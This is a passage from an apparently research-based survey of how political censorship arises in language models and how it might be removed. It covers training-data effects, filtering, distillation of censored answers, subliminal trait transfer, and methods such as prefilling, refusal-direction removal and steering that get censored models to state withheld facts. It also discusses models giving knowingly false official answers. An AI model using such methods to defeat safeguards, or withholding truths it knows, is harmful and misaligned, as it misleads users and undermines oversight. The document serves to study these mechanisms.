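All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions almost 80 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both replied that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that it isn't, and that China's socialist system is a form of democracy.

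That reply is a state-aligned answer, one of the three forms of political censorship, and nobody had trained the model to censor. So official text in pretraining is enough, at least in this setting, to produce that form. The experiment doesn't show that it produces refusals or deflections. It also measures something broader than censorship, because an answer can be more favourable to a government without leaving anything out.

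The size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Llama 2's training data contained little Chinese text to counterbalance the new articles, which were all added in one block near the end of training. A model trained on the same 6,400 articles mixed in with hundreds of millions of other Chinese documents would probably change much less. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but acknowledge they don't know how closely additional pretraining resembles the way companies train commercial models.

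The scripted articles were all in Chinese and affected answers to Chinese questions most. Among the other languages tested, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers also changed. Removing official text in only one language would therefore leave some of its influence if the same accounts remained in related languages.

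Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o's answers and 88 percent for those of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues also repeated several of their tests on models current when the paper came out in 2026.

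American companies had no obvious reason to train their models to praise the Chinese government only in Chinese, so the training text is a likely cause. That text seems to have included the official articles, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic, given the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them correctly. Chinese speakers might still write more favourably about their government for reasons other than state control, so Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain by anything peculiar to China.

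Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affects its refusals more than the language of the question does, so skewed text doesn't explain everything. The text seems to influence how favourable an answer is, while refusals seem to depend more on what a developer does after pretraining. Both may contribute to a single answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that R1's answers on some sensitive themes used more vocabulary from official outlets such as the *People's Daily*. R1 could have picked up that vocabulary in pretraining and learned only later when to use it.

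Filtering official text out of the corpus also wouldn't restore the posts and articles that the state deleted from the censored web. It would only leave less text on the subject. A developer could make up the difference with documents from Taiwan, Hong Kong or the Chinese diaspora. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each, and would need to judge what a balanced account of a political dispute is, because filtering can't determine that.

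### Can a filter make a model ignorant?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing a subject from the pretraining data leaves a model with a lasting lack of knowledge about it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One trained on the full corpus, and another on the corpus without any of the documents the blocklist caught, which made up 8 to 10 percent of the total. For a third, they also used the classifier in the last part of training, so that fewer documents were removed. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so differences between them did not come from the amount of training data.

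The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on this test, against 25 percent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On tests of other subjects and of general reasoning, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

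O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training. The post-training method used for comparison was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activations. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, because the knowledge was still in the weights, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

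Filtering did well on the tests of durability and selectivity, as far as the benchmarks could show. Its one obvious weakness was that the filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt, even if they had not learned them in training. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking impaired their use of the abstract, and a model with both protections withstood more kinds of attack than a model with only one. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

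The mechanism should apply to political history. If no document in the corpus mentions an obscure dissident, the model can't provide facts about her, and this gap will look the same as any other gap in its knowledge. Many small historical facts appear in only a few documents, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on such precise knowledge.

The resistance to fine-tuning is less likely to carry over. A model needs many documents to learn the large body of technical detail in hazardous biology, but the main facts about June 1989 fit in a paragraph. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that getting good training text would be a serious obstacle for anyone trying to restore the biology, since the dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas anyone can download thousands of encyclopedia articles about the protests in different languages. But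 a few corrections may still leave the model with many other beliefs that presuppose the old account, as discussed in the first section.

Filtering's weakness with supplied text would matter even more because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A model trained on no text about a protest can summarize a news report about it as well as any other model, so a government that relied on filtering would have to control the search results too. Training a model to refuse can also cover questions where the user supplies the facts, which gives a developer who wants to censor a reason to go beyond filtering. Companies also seem not to have filtered thoroughly enough to remove the best-known subjects, since GLM-Z1 could not otherwise have given detailed answers about Tiananmen in English.

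A state might replace facts with false ones instead of only deleting them. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar because they thought a model that had learned false biology would be harder to teach the truth. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents, either adding subtle errors or changing the text so drastically that it kept returning to high-school biology, and added the results to the last part of pretraining. This didn't improve much on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still drew the model's attention to the subject, which helped it guess. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced errors that didn't form a coherent alternative.

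Official propaganda has the coherence that those documents lacked. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a large amount of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Editors who work from a central script produce consistent wording almost by design. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured factual knowledge and the other measured favourable answers. Together they suggest that a state could more easily get a model to repeat a consistent official position than teach it many unconnected falsehoods.

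### The case for keeping unwanted text

Filtering can also make a model harder to control later. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from the corpus made a model less likely to write such text but worse at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model trained on more toxic text might be easier to make polite.

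Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and changing one disturbs others. Li and colleagues measure a feature's *entanglement* by its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here each v is a vector of length 1 that points in its feature's direction. A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy transformer with four dimensions and 12 features, the average entanglement can't fall below about 0.43. A feature that was rare in the training data started with much higher entanglement than the rest, but its entanglement fell towards their average as the researchers added more examples of it.

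They then trained a series of language models with about a billion weights each. Each model's training data contained the same amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the corpus, in steps of 5 percentage points. To see how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's internal activations. Probes on the model with 25 percent 4chan data were slightly more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, and more attention heads had a very accurate probe.

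Next, the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the outputs of the 30 most relevant attention heads. The table below gives the results for the clean model and the model trained with 10 percent 4chan data. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and both scores run from 0 to 100. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

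| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering on both, it was less toxic, and its predictions worsened by almost the same amount as the clean model's. On ToxiGen, it also did better with weak steering than the clean model did with strong steering. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so weak steering gives a fairer comparison. The advantage shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the corpus, and it also depended on the training method.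 After preference training, which rewards the better of two answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model with 10 percent 4chan data. After training on example answers, the two models' scores differed by less than two points.

These findings seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where leaving text out worked well. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better for knowledge than for *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A model can't state a precise fact it never learned, but it can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact. It can therefore pick up those tendencies from almost anywhere, and it may need examples of bad behaviour to recognize what to avoid. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it on politics.

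Political censorship involves both knowledge and propensity. Knowing what happened in June 1989 is knowledge, whereas refusing to discuss it, or describing it in official terms, is a propensity. If the hypothesis is right, someone who wants to reduce state-aligned answers may do better to keep some official text in the corpus, so that the model learns to tell official wording from other accounts and post-training can discourage the official wording. A model trained without any official text may repeat a press release from its prompt because it doesn't recognize the style. It might help more to mark the official text clearly, or to use training methods that direct what the model learns from it into chosen weights.

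By the same argument, a developer who wants a model to consistently refuse questions about a banned subject has to leave it with some knowledge of that subject. A model that has never read about the subject can't reliably recognize questions about it, so users who mention it indirectly, or paste in an article, would get an ordinary answer. I am extending a result about toxicity here, and it may not carry over, because abusive language is easier to recognize from its wording than a political position is.

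### How censored behaviour passes from one model to another

Post-training data often comes from other models. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, based on versions of Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 examples of R1's outputs. If everything R1 wrote carried its censorship, the students should have learned it too.

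The students inherited almost none of R1's censorship. When Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, each student censored about 15 to 30 (0.15 to 0.30 percent). Usually, the student wrote some reasoning, often of little relevance, and then refused or gave a template answer. Many of the prompts concerned the Tiananmen massacre. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped into the 800,000 examples, but they could not check those examples.

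They then deliberately added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mix. With all 30, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, or 95.5 percent. With ten randomly chosen examples, the rate was 82 percent. With ten examples that all used the same refusal sentence, it was 98.5 percent, perhaps because one sentence is easier to memorize than ten different statements.

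The two results suggest that the examples matter much more than the teacher. R1's answers on mathematics and code taught the students very little about Taiwan, while 30 censored answers taught them the censorship quickly. Filtering political refusals and stock statements out of distillation data should therefore work well if the filter catches nearly all of them. A filter that let through ten of these answers in a set of this size could fail almost completely. In a set of 800,000, ten would probably have much less effect.

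The 30 examples may partly have strengthened a tendency that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already had. The model came from a Chinese developer and, as Frank found, already gave official answers to provocative questions in Chinese. Repeating the experiment with a model not already trained to give official answers would show more clearly how much the examples can do alone.

As the number of Taiwan examples grew, the student also censored more questions on ten sensitive subjects that were not in the examples, and it began to answer ordinary science questions without reasoning first, as R1 does when it censors. A handful of identifiable documents can thus change a model's behaviour well beyond their subject. Removing those documents before training would prevent all of this, but deleting them afterwards would not change the weights.

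### Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

This filter can only catch censored behaviour that is visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait from text generated by a teacher model even when the trait isn't visible in that text. They observed this effect, which they called *subliminal learning*, when the teacher and student shared the same base model, but not when their base models differed.

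Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

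The preference for cats probably carries over because the instruction slightly changes how likely the teacher is to produce each number. A student with the same underlying weights can match those probabilities by making a similar internal change, which also produces that preference. This would explain why the shared base model matters, since in a network that began with different weights, the same probabilities would correspond to a different internal change.

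The effect is fragile even when the base model is the same. Nief and colleagues studied students fine-tuned with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the addition BA can be, and α sets its strength. The trait transferred best at intermediate ranks, for example 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the hidden instructions. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves 50 percent of the time when tested with the same instructions used in training. With no instructions, it named them 13 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent before training. The original study also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so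 it is unclear whether the same limits apply to those models.

Subliminal learning shouldn't be expected to pass R1's censorship to the six distilled models, because R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3 and the distilled models are built on Qwen and Llama. The near-absence of censorship in those models fits that expectation. But if a company trains a new model on the outputs of an older, censored model with the same base, checking the text for political content might not be enough to keep the censorship out. Whether political censorship can pass this way is unknown. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, and a preference for wolves is a much simpler trait than avoiding a particular set of questions.

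## Does a censored model still know the facts it withholds?

If a censored model never learned the facts it leaves out, a developer who wants factual answers has to teach it those facts. If it did learn them, it still has the knowledge but withholds it, and someone might be able to remove the censorship without teaching the model anything. Much of the disagreement about whether censorship can be removed is about which case is more common.

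For practical purposes, a model knows a fact if some prompt that doesn't contain the fact gets the model to state it more often than guessing would. By this standard, a few detailed, correct answers are stronger evidence of what a model knows than any number of refusals. However, they show only that the censorship can be removed, and the policy that withholds the facts could still depend on components throughout the network.

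### What the model knew before post-training

The most direct way to find out what a model learned in pretraining is to examine its base model. Qwen3.5-9B-Base accurately completes ordinary text on the sensitive subjects, so a lack of facts in the corpus can't explain why its post-trained version is one of the two models that received the highest possible score for state alignment in Frank's tests.

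But the base model already shows some of the same behaviour. When a researcher asks it a question in chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, it gives some state-aligned or evasive answers. In that format, the most likely continuation is an assistant's typical answer. The corpus may have included answers from earlier Chinese chatbots, or example conversations that the developer added late in pretraining, but this is a guess. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. A developer who undid all of it would probably get a model that states the facts more readily but still censors a little.

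This evidence comes from only one model, and an accurate completion depends partly on how the researcher begins the text. A sentence that starts "Soldiers opened fire on" already contains most of the answer. The base model's completions also reflect only what it learned before post-training, which might have overwritten some of that knowledge. Researchers have to test the finished model to find out what remains.

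### Knowing in English and refusing in Chinese

GLM-Z1's detailed English answers about Tiananmen, described earlier, show that a finished model can know facts that it withholds in another language. How much the model's behaviour changes with the language is less certain. In Chinese, GLM-Z1 refused three of Frank's 16 accusatory or provocative questions (18.8 percent), though another table in the same paper counts four refusals. It refused none of the equally harsh questions in English, but a difference of three in 16 could easily be chance.

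Microsoft's Phi-4 had the same refusal rates as GLM-Z1, 0 percent in English and 18.8 percent in Chinese. Frank argues that Chinese models refuse a subject even when asked about it mildly, whereas Phi-4 refuses only harsh wording. This can't be checked for GLM-Z1, which received no mild questions in Chinese. The two models differ more clearly in the answers they did give, with GLM-Z1's Chinese answers averaging 3.75 on the five-point scale of state alignment and Phi-4's averaging 1.83.

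A model might also learn a fact from English text and be unable to retrieve it in Chinese. Results from GLM-4-9B, which has the same developer and architecture as GLM-Z1, make this explanation less likely. Human readers judged 88 percent of its answers to Chinese questions accurate and found no official framing. According to Frank, the two models differ in their post-training, which for GLM-Z1 included reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. If both models learned from similar corpora, the facts were available to GLM-Z1 in Chinese too, and something in its post-training changed how it uses them.

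### Getting a censored model to state the facts

Comparing languages helps only when a model answers freely in one of them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests more general methods. Researchers who study dishonesty in AI systems usually train a model to lie and then test whether they can detect its lies, but such a model may be unrealistically easy to catch. The paper instead uses Chinese open-weight models, whose censorship was not created for an experiment.

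The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Xinjiang and the Great Leap Forward, and asked Qwen3-32B each question five times. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest accuracy scores, used ten to tune their methods and tested them on the other 90. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false answer scored near 0, so the selection favoured questions that Qwen3 answers falsely over questions it refuses.

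To list correct facts, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, split them into more than 1,500 separate facts, and had Gemini 3 Flash verify each one. Gemini then judged whether each new answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. Both models come from American companies, so strictly speaking the test measures how often a Chinese model agrees with American ones. That hardly matters for whether the "Tank Man" photograph exists, but it matters more for a subject like Taiwan, where the dispute is partly about which description is correct.

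With no special method, Qwen3-32B stated 45 percent of the facts in an average answer. Over ten pooled answers to each question, it knew 69 percent, counting a fact as known if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. Simply asking again therefore revealed facts that the model often left out. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also reads images, stated 14 percent in an average answer and knew about 26 percent by the pooled count. The table shows the pooled figure for each method.

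| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Researcher writes the start of the model's answer | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Researcher writes the start of a user message, and the model continues it | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Plain text without the chat format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers placed before the question | 85.9% | 49.7% |
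| Removing a direction linked to refusal | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Activation steering towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Neither the examples nor the training data covered the sensitive subjects, so they could not have taught the models the missing facts. The fine-tuning data consisted of honest answers given despite an instruction to deceive, and admissions of an earlier deception. After training on this data, the smaller model stated nearly three times as many facts about Chinese politics as before.

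In the plain-text method, the researchers wrote a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question, added a comment that a more objective system would have answered differently, and let the model continue. This drops the chat format and asks the model to write as a character who isn't censored, so the result doesn't show that the chat format alone triggers the censorship. The transcript also hints at the kind of answer the researchers wanted. A model that knew nothing about Xinjiang could guess that an "unbiased" account would mention restrictions on language or religion, but it would be very unlikely to guess another fact on the list, that people remember the 1989 protests for a statue called the Goddess of Democracy.

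Some of the methods seem to work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. Putting answers to random chat questions before a sensitive question also made the models more truthful, as did fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on the same instructions with answers written by a DeepSeek model lowered honesty scores.

The plain-text method and the 16 examples need no access to the weights, so Casademunt and colleagues could also try them on much larger models. Over ten answers, a May 2025 version of R1 stated 26 percent of the facts with neither method, 87 percent with plain text and 92 percent with the examples. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 41 percent to 92 percent with plain text and 87 percent with the examples, and Qwen3.5-397B rose from about 40 percent to about 80 and 67 percent respectively. This is strong evidence that R1 knows most of the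 well-known history that its template answers leave out.

### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also showed each Qwen3 model its own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B scored 86 percent and the smaller model 83 percent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92 and 96 percent on the same two sets of answers. The scores weight true and false answers equally, so guessing would score 50 percent. Leaving out answers that were hard to classify made the task easier.

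The models did worse when asked directly whether they had just written anything inaccurate. The smaller one answered yes after 21 percent of its untruthful answers and 52 percent of its truthful ones. It did better as a judge, which suggests that it has some access to the truth. But it might only have recognised the style of official statements and learned from other text that such statements are often disputed, without knowing what they leave out.

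Casademunt and colleagues also tested this by training a probe on the models' activations. The training data were pairs of conversations in which the same true sentence, such as one about the blue whale, follows an instruction to give either accurate or inaccurate information. Although the probe had no training on Chinese politics, it separated true from false answers on the sensitive subjects with 71 percent accuracy in Qwen3-32B and 83 percent in the smaller model. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But because both conversations in a pair contain the same true sentence, the probe may have learned to detect an intention to mislead, or just a context in which false statements are likely.

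### Why a perfect probe can mean nothing

Frank trained probes for a simpler task, distinguishing 24 prompts on sensitive subjects such as Tibet and Hong Kong from 24 matched controls. In all nine models, the probes classified every prompt correctly at every layer tested.

That result is worthless as evidence, because of the number of dimensions. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the prompt by whether the total exceeds a threshold. In Qwen3-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. To classify the 48 prompts perfectly, the weights w need only satisfy 48 equations:

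w · xᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 48

Here yᵢ is 1 for a sensitive prompt and 0 for a control. With 4,096 weights to choose, a solution exists for any set of labels as long as the 48 vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Frank confirmed this by shuffling the labels at random and training new probes, which still reached 100 percent accuracy on their training prompts. Probes that separated food from technology also reached 100 percent.

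A better test uses subjects that the probe has never seen. Frank trained each probe on five of the six subjects and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until every subject had been left out once. Accuracy ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent across eight models, compared with about 50 percent, or chance, when the labels were shuffled. However, each test covered only two to eight prompts, and these figures come from each model's best layer. Accuracy averaged over a fixed range of middle layers was 79 percent for GLM-4 and 83 percent for Phi-4.

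The models therefore represent something the sensitive subjects have in common, though not necessarily their sensitivity. The controls were all on subjects outside Chinese politics. If most of them were also about other countries, a probe trained on Tibet would work on Hong Kong even if it had only learned to detect China.

### Recognition without censorship

Whatever the probes detect doesn't determine how a model answers. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) compares four models whose probes scored between 93.8 and 99 percent on unseen subjects. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B and a distilled version of R1 mostly gave official accounts, GLM-4-9B mostly gave accurate answers, and Phi-4-mini was mostly evasive.

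Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, seems to recognise the subjects without censoring them. Probes on it were highly accurate, yet it refused none of the English prompts and 6.2 percent of the Chinese ones. Frank concludes that models learn recognition and censorship separately, and that Yi's post-training never connected the two. The evidence for Yi is weaker than for the other models. Frank excluded it from the main results because of data quality problems and reported its refusals without a score for state alignment, so Yi could still be giving official accounts that a count of refusals would miss. GLM-4-9B is better evidence for the same conclusion because human readers checked its answers.

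### What a recovered answer leaves open

A model can also recognise a subject as sensitive without knowing its history. A network could learn from a few hundred example refusals that "Tiananmen" belongs with other sensitive names, even if its training data contained no account of what happened there. A probe for sensitivity would work as well on that network as on one trained on every account.

Answers obtained by suppressing refusals need checking, because a model that no longer refuses will write something whether or not it knows the facts. When Frank removed a political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Casademunt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing a direction linked to refusal cut refusals from 18 percent to less than 1 percent and raised the share of facts included in an average answer from 14 to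 about 25 percent, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact from 45 to 58 percent. These contradictions were probably a mix of official claims and inventions, neither of which is recovered knowledge.

Even after fine-tuning, the smaller model contradicted 20 percent of the facts more often than it stated them, and never mentioned another 7 percent. It may still have been withholding these facts, or it may not have known them. Casademunt and colleagues say its lower scores could reflect either stronger censorship or lower general ability.

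Their questions also favoured facts that models are likely to know. They told GPT-5.2 to choose the best-known aspects of each subject, and kept a fact only if it appeared at least three times in GPT-4.1 mini's 20 answers. Facts this well known probably appear in thousands of documents. The length of a minor dissident's prison sentence might appear in five, so a small model could fail to learn it even if nobody had filtered the corpus or trained the model to censor.

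Researchers could test for this by asking the model about equally obscure people elsewhere, such as minor dissidents in countries whose politics its developer has no reason to censor. They could match the two groups by how often each name appears in an open corpus such as CulturaX. A model that knew little about either group would probably be ignorant. If it could describe the foreign dissidents but not the Chinese ones, rarity would be a poor explanation, and researchers could then use the methods above to check whether the missing facts were still in the weights.

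## What does fine-tuning on reward signals change inside the model?

The reward signal used in post-training depends only on the text of the model's answers. If a developer rewards official answers to questions about June 1989, the model can score well by changing its answers, without losing anything it learned about 1989 in pretraining. This may be why many censored models can still state the facts they usually withhold.

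### From a score to a change in the weights

The developer starts with two copies of a model that can already follow instructions. One copy, the *reference model*, stays fixed while training changes the other. For each prompt, the second copy writes several answers, choosing its words partly at random, and a reward function scores them. The training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of each answer, then adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average scores for their prompt become more likely and the others less likely. It repeats the process with new prompts.

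If this goes on long enough, the model may start producing strange text that happens to score well. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty when the model's answers drift away from what the reference model would have written. The quantity to maximize is

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer that the model samples. The reward for that answer is r(x, y), and E means the average over prompts and sampled answers. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models:

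KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

It is zero if their probabilities match for every answer, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The developer chooses a positive number β. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, while a small β gives the reward more influence.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a question about June 1989 factually 90 percent of the time and gives the official account the other 10 percent. The developer sets a reward of 1 for the official account and 0 for the factual answer. For a given prompt, the answers that maximize J follow a known formula:

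π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.2, exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the two kinds of answer have these relative weights:

factual answer = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

official account = 0.1 × 148 = 14.8

The trained model would give the official account 94 percent of the time, but only 23 percent of the time with β = 1. The training set might also include a question about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, for which both kinds of answer earn the same reward. The formula would then multiply the probabilities of both kinds by the same number, so their proportions wouldn't change.

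This behaviour could come from a network that detects questions about June 1989 and switches to the official account, or from one that no longer encodes what happened. Both networks would have the same value of J on these two prompts, because neither the reward nor the penalty depends on a network's internals. The penalty would separate them if the training set also included a question about why the European Union restricts arms sales to China. The second network would answer it worse than the reference model does, and would incur a penalty with no extra reward to offset it. Training also starts from a network that encodes the facts, and changing when the network uses them probably takes a smaller adjustment than erasing them. But the objective doesn't guarantee that the network keeps them, and a fact that no training prompt draws on could disappear without affecting J.

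Censorship can also depend on the task as well as the subject. Naseh and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 to summarize and translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship in either task. R1 almost always censors its answers to direct questions about the same subjects. Its training may have included many censored answers to questions and few or no censored summaries.

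It isn't clear whether reward training caused R1's censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) lists four stages in the model's post-training: training on example reasoning, reward training on reasoning tasks, training on further examples selected from the model's own output, and general reward training. R1 could have learned to censor at any stage that used general questions.

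### Do a few components account for the change?

Much of the research on what this kind of training does inside a model concerns toxic language, and uses a method called *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO aims at the same objective as reward training but needs neither a separate reward function nor sampled answers. The developer supplies pairs of answers to each prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and adjusts the weights to reduce

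loss = −log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability, and the rejected answer a lower one, than the reference model does.

Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO reduces toxicity by turning down a few *toxic neurons*. An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum:

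MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the text. A toxic neuron's vector makes insults and swear words more likely. Lee and colleagues found that these vectors were still there after training, but that small changes in earlier layers made the neurons activate less strongly. The neurons could still make toxic text more likely if something strongly activated them again.

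In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether this bypass was large enough to explain the result. They trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Then, in the original models, they changed only selected neurons, setting each to its average activation after DPO. If the toxic neurons were responsible, changing only them should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by a separate classifier.

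| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Original with all toxicity-reducing neurons changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons accounted for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, the oldest and smallest of the models, and for only about 3 percent in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Just over half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity than before and the others contributed more, which left a modest net reduction in each layer. Part of this reduction came from increased activity in neurons whose vectors point away from toxicity.

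The last column is less informative than it looks because it includes every neuron whose change reduced toxicity, roughly half the network's MLP neurons, and excludes those whose change increased it. This selection makes a large effect unsurprising. The models' text also matched ordinary Wikipedia sentences slightly less well.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues confirmed one part of Lee and colleagues' account, that training leaves the material that produces toxic text in place. The neurons' vectors hardly moved, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after training (1 would mean exactly the same direction). But the change that suppresses toxic text is spread across the MLP blocks, so a developer couldn't reverse it by restoring a few hundred neurons.

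Political censorship may need a more specialised mechanism than avoiding swearing does. A model can avoid swearing by being slightly more polite everywhere, but to censor politics it has to treat some questions differently from others that closely resemble them. Still, the DPO results show that small changes to each weight can change nearly every neuron's activity, so censorship isn't necessarily in one place even when a model's weights hardly differ from its base model's.

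Wei and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, found that removing the 3 percent of a model's weights most important to safety undid its safety training. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is still 210 million. The behaviour could still depend on contributions from the whole network and fail when the most important ones are removed. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), researchers have also edited or compressed R1 to remove the weights most associated with its political censorship, and report that it then answers sensitive questions with little loss on general benchmarks.

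### Is the change mostly in the first few words?

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. The penalty in the objective suggests why. A model writes one token at a time, so the log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens:

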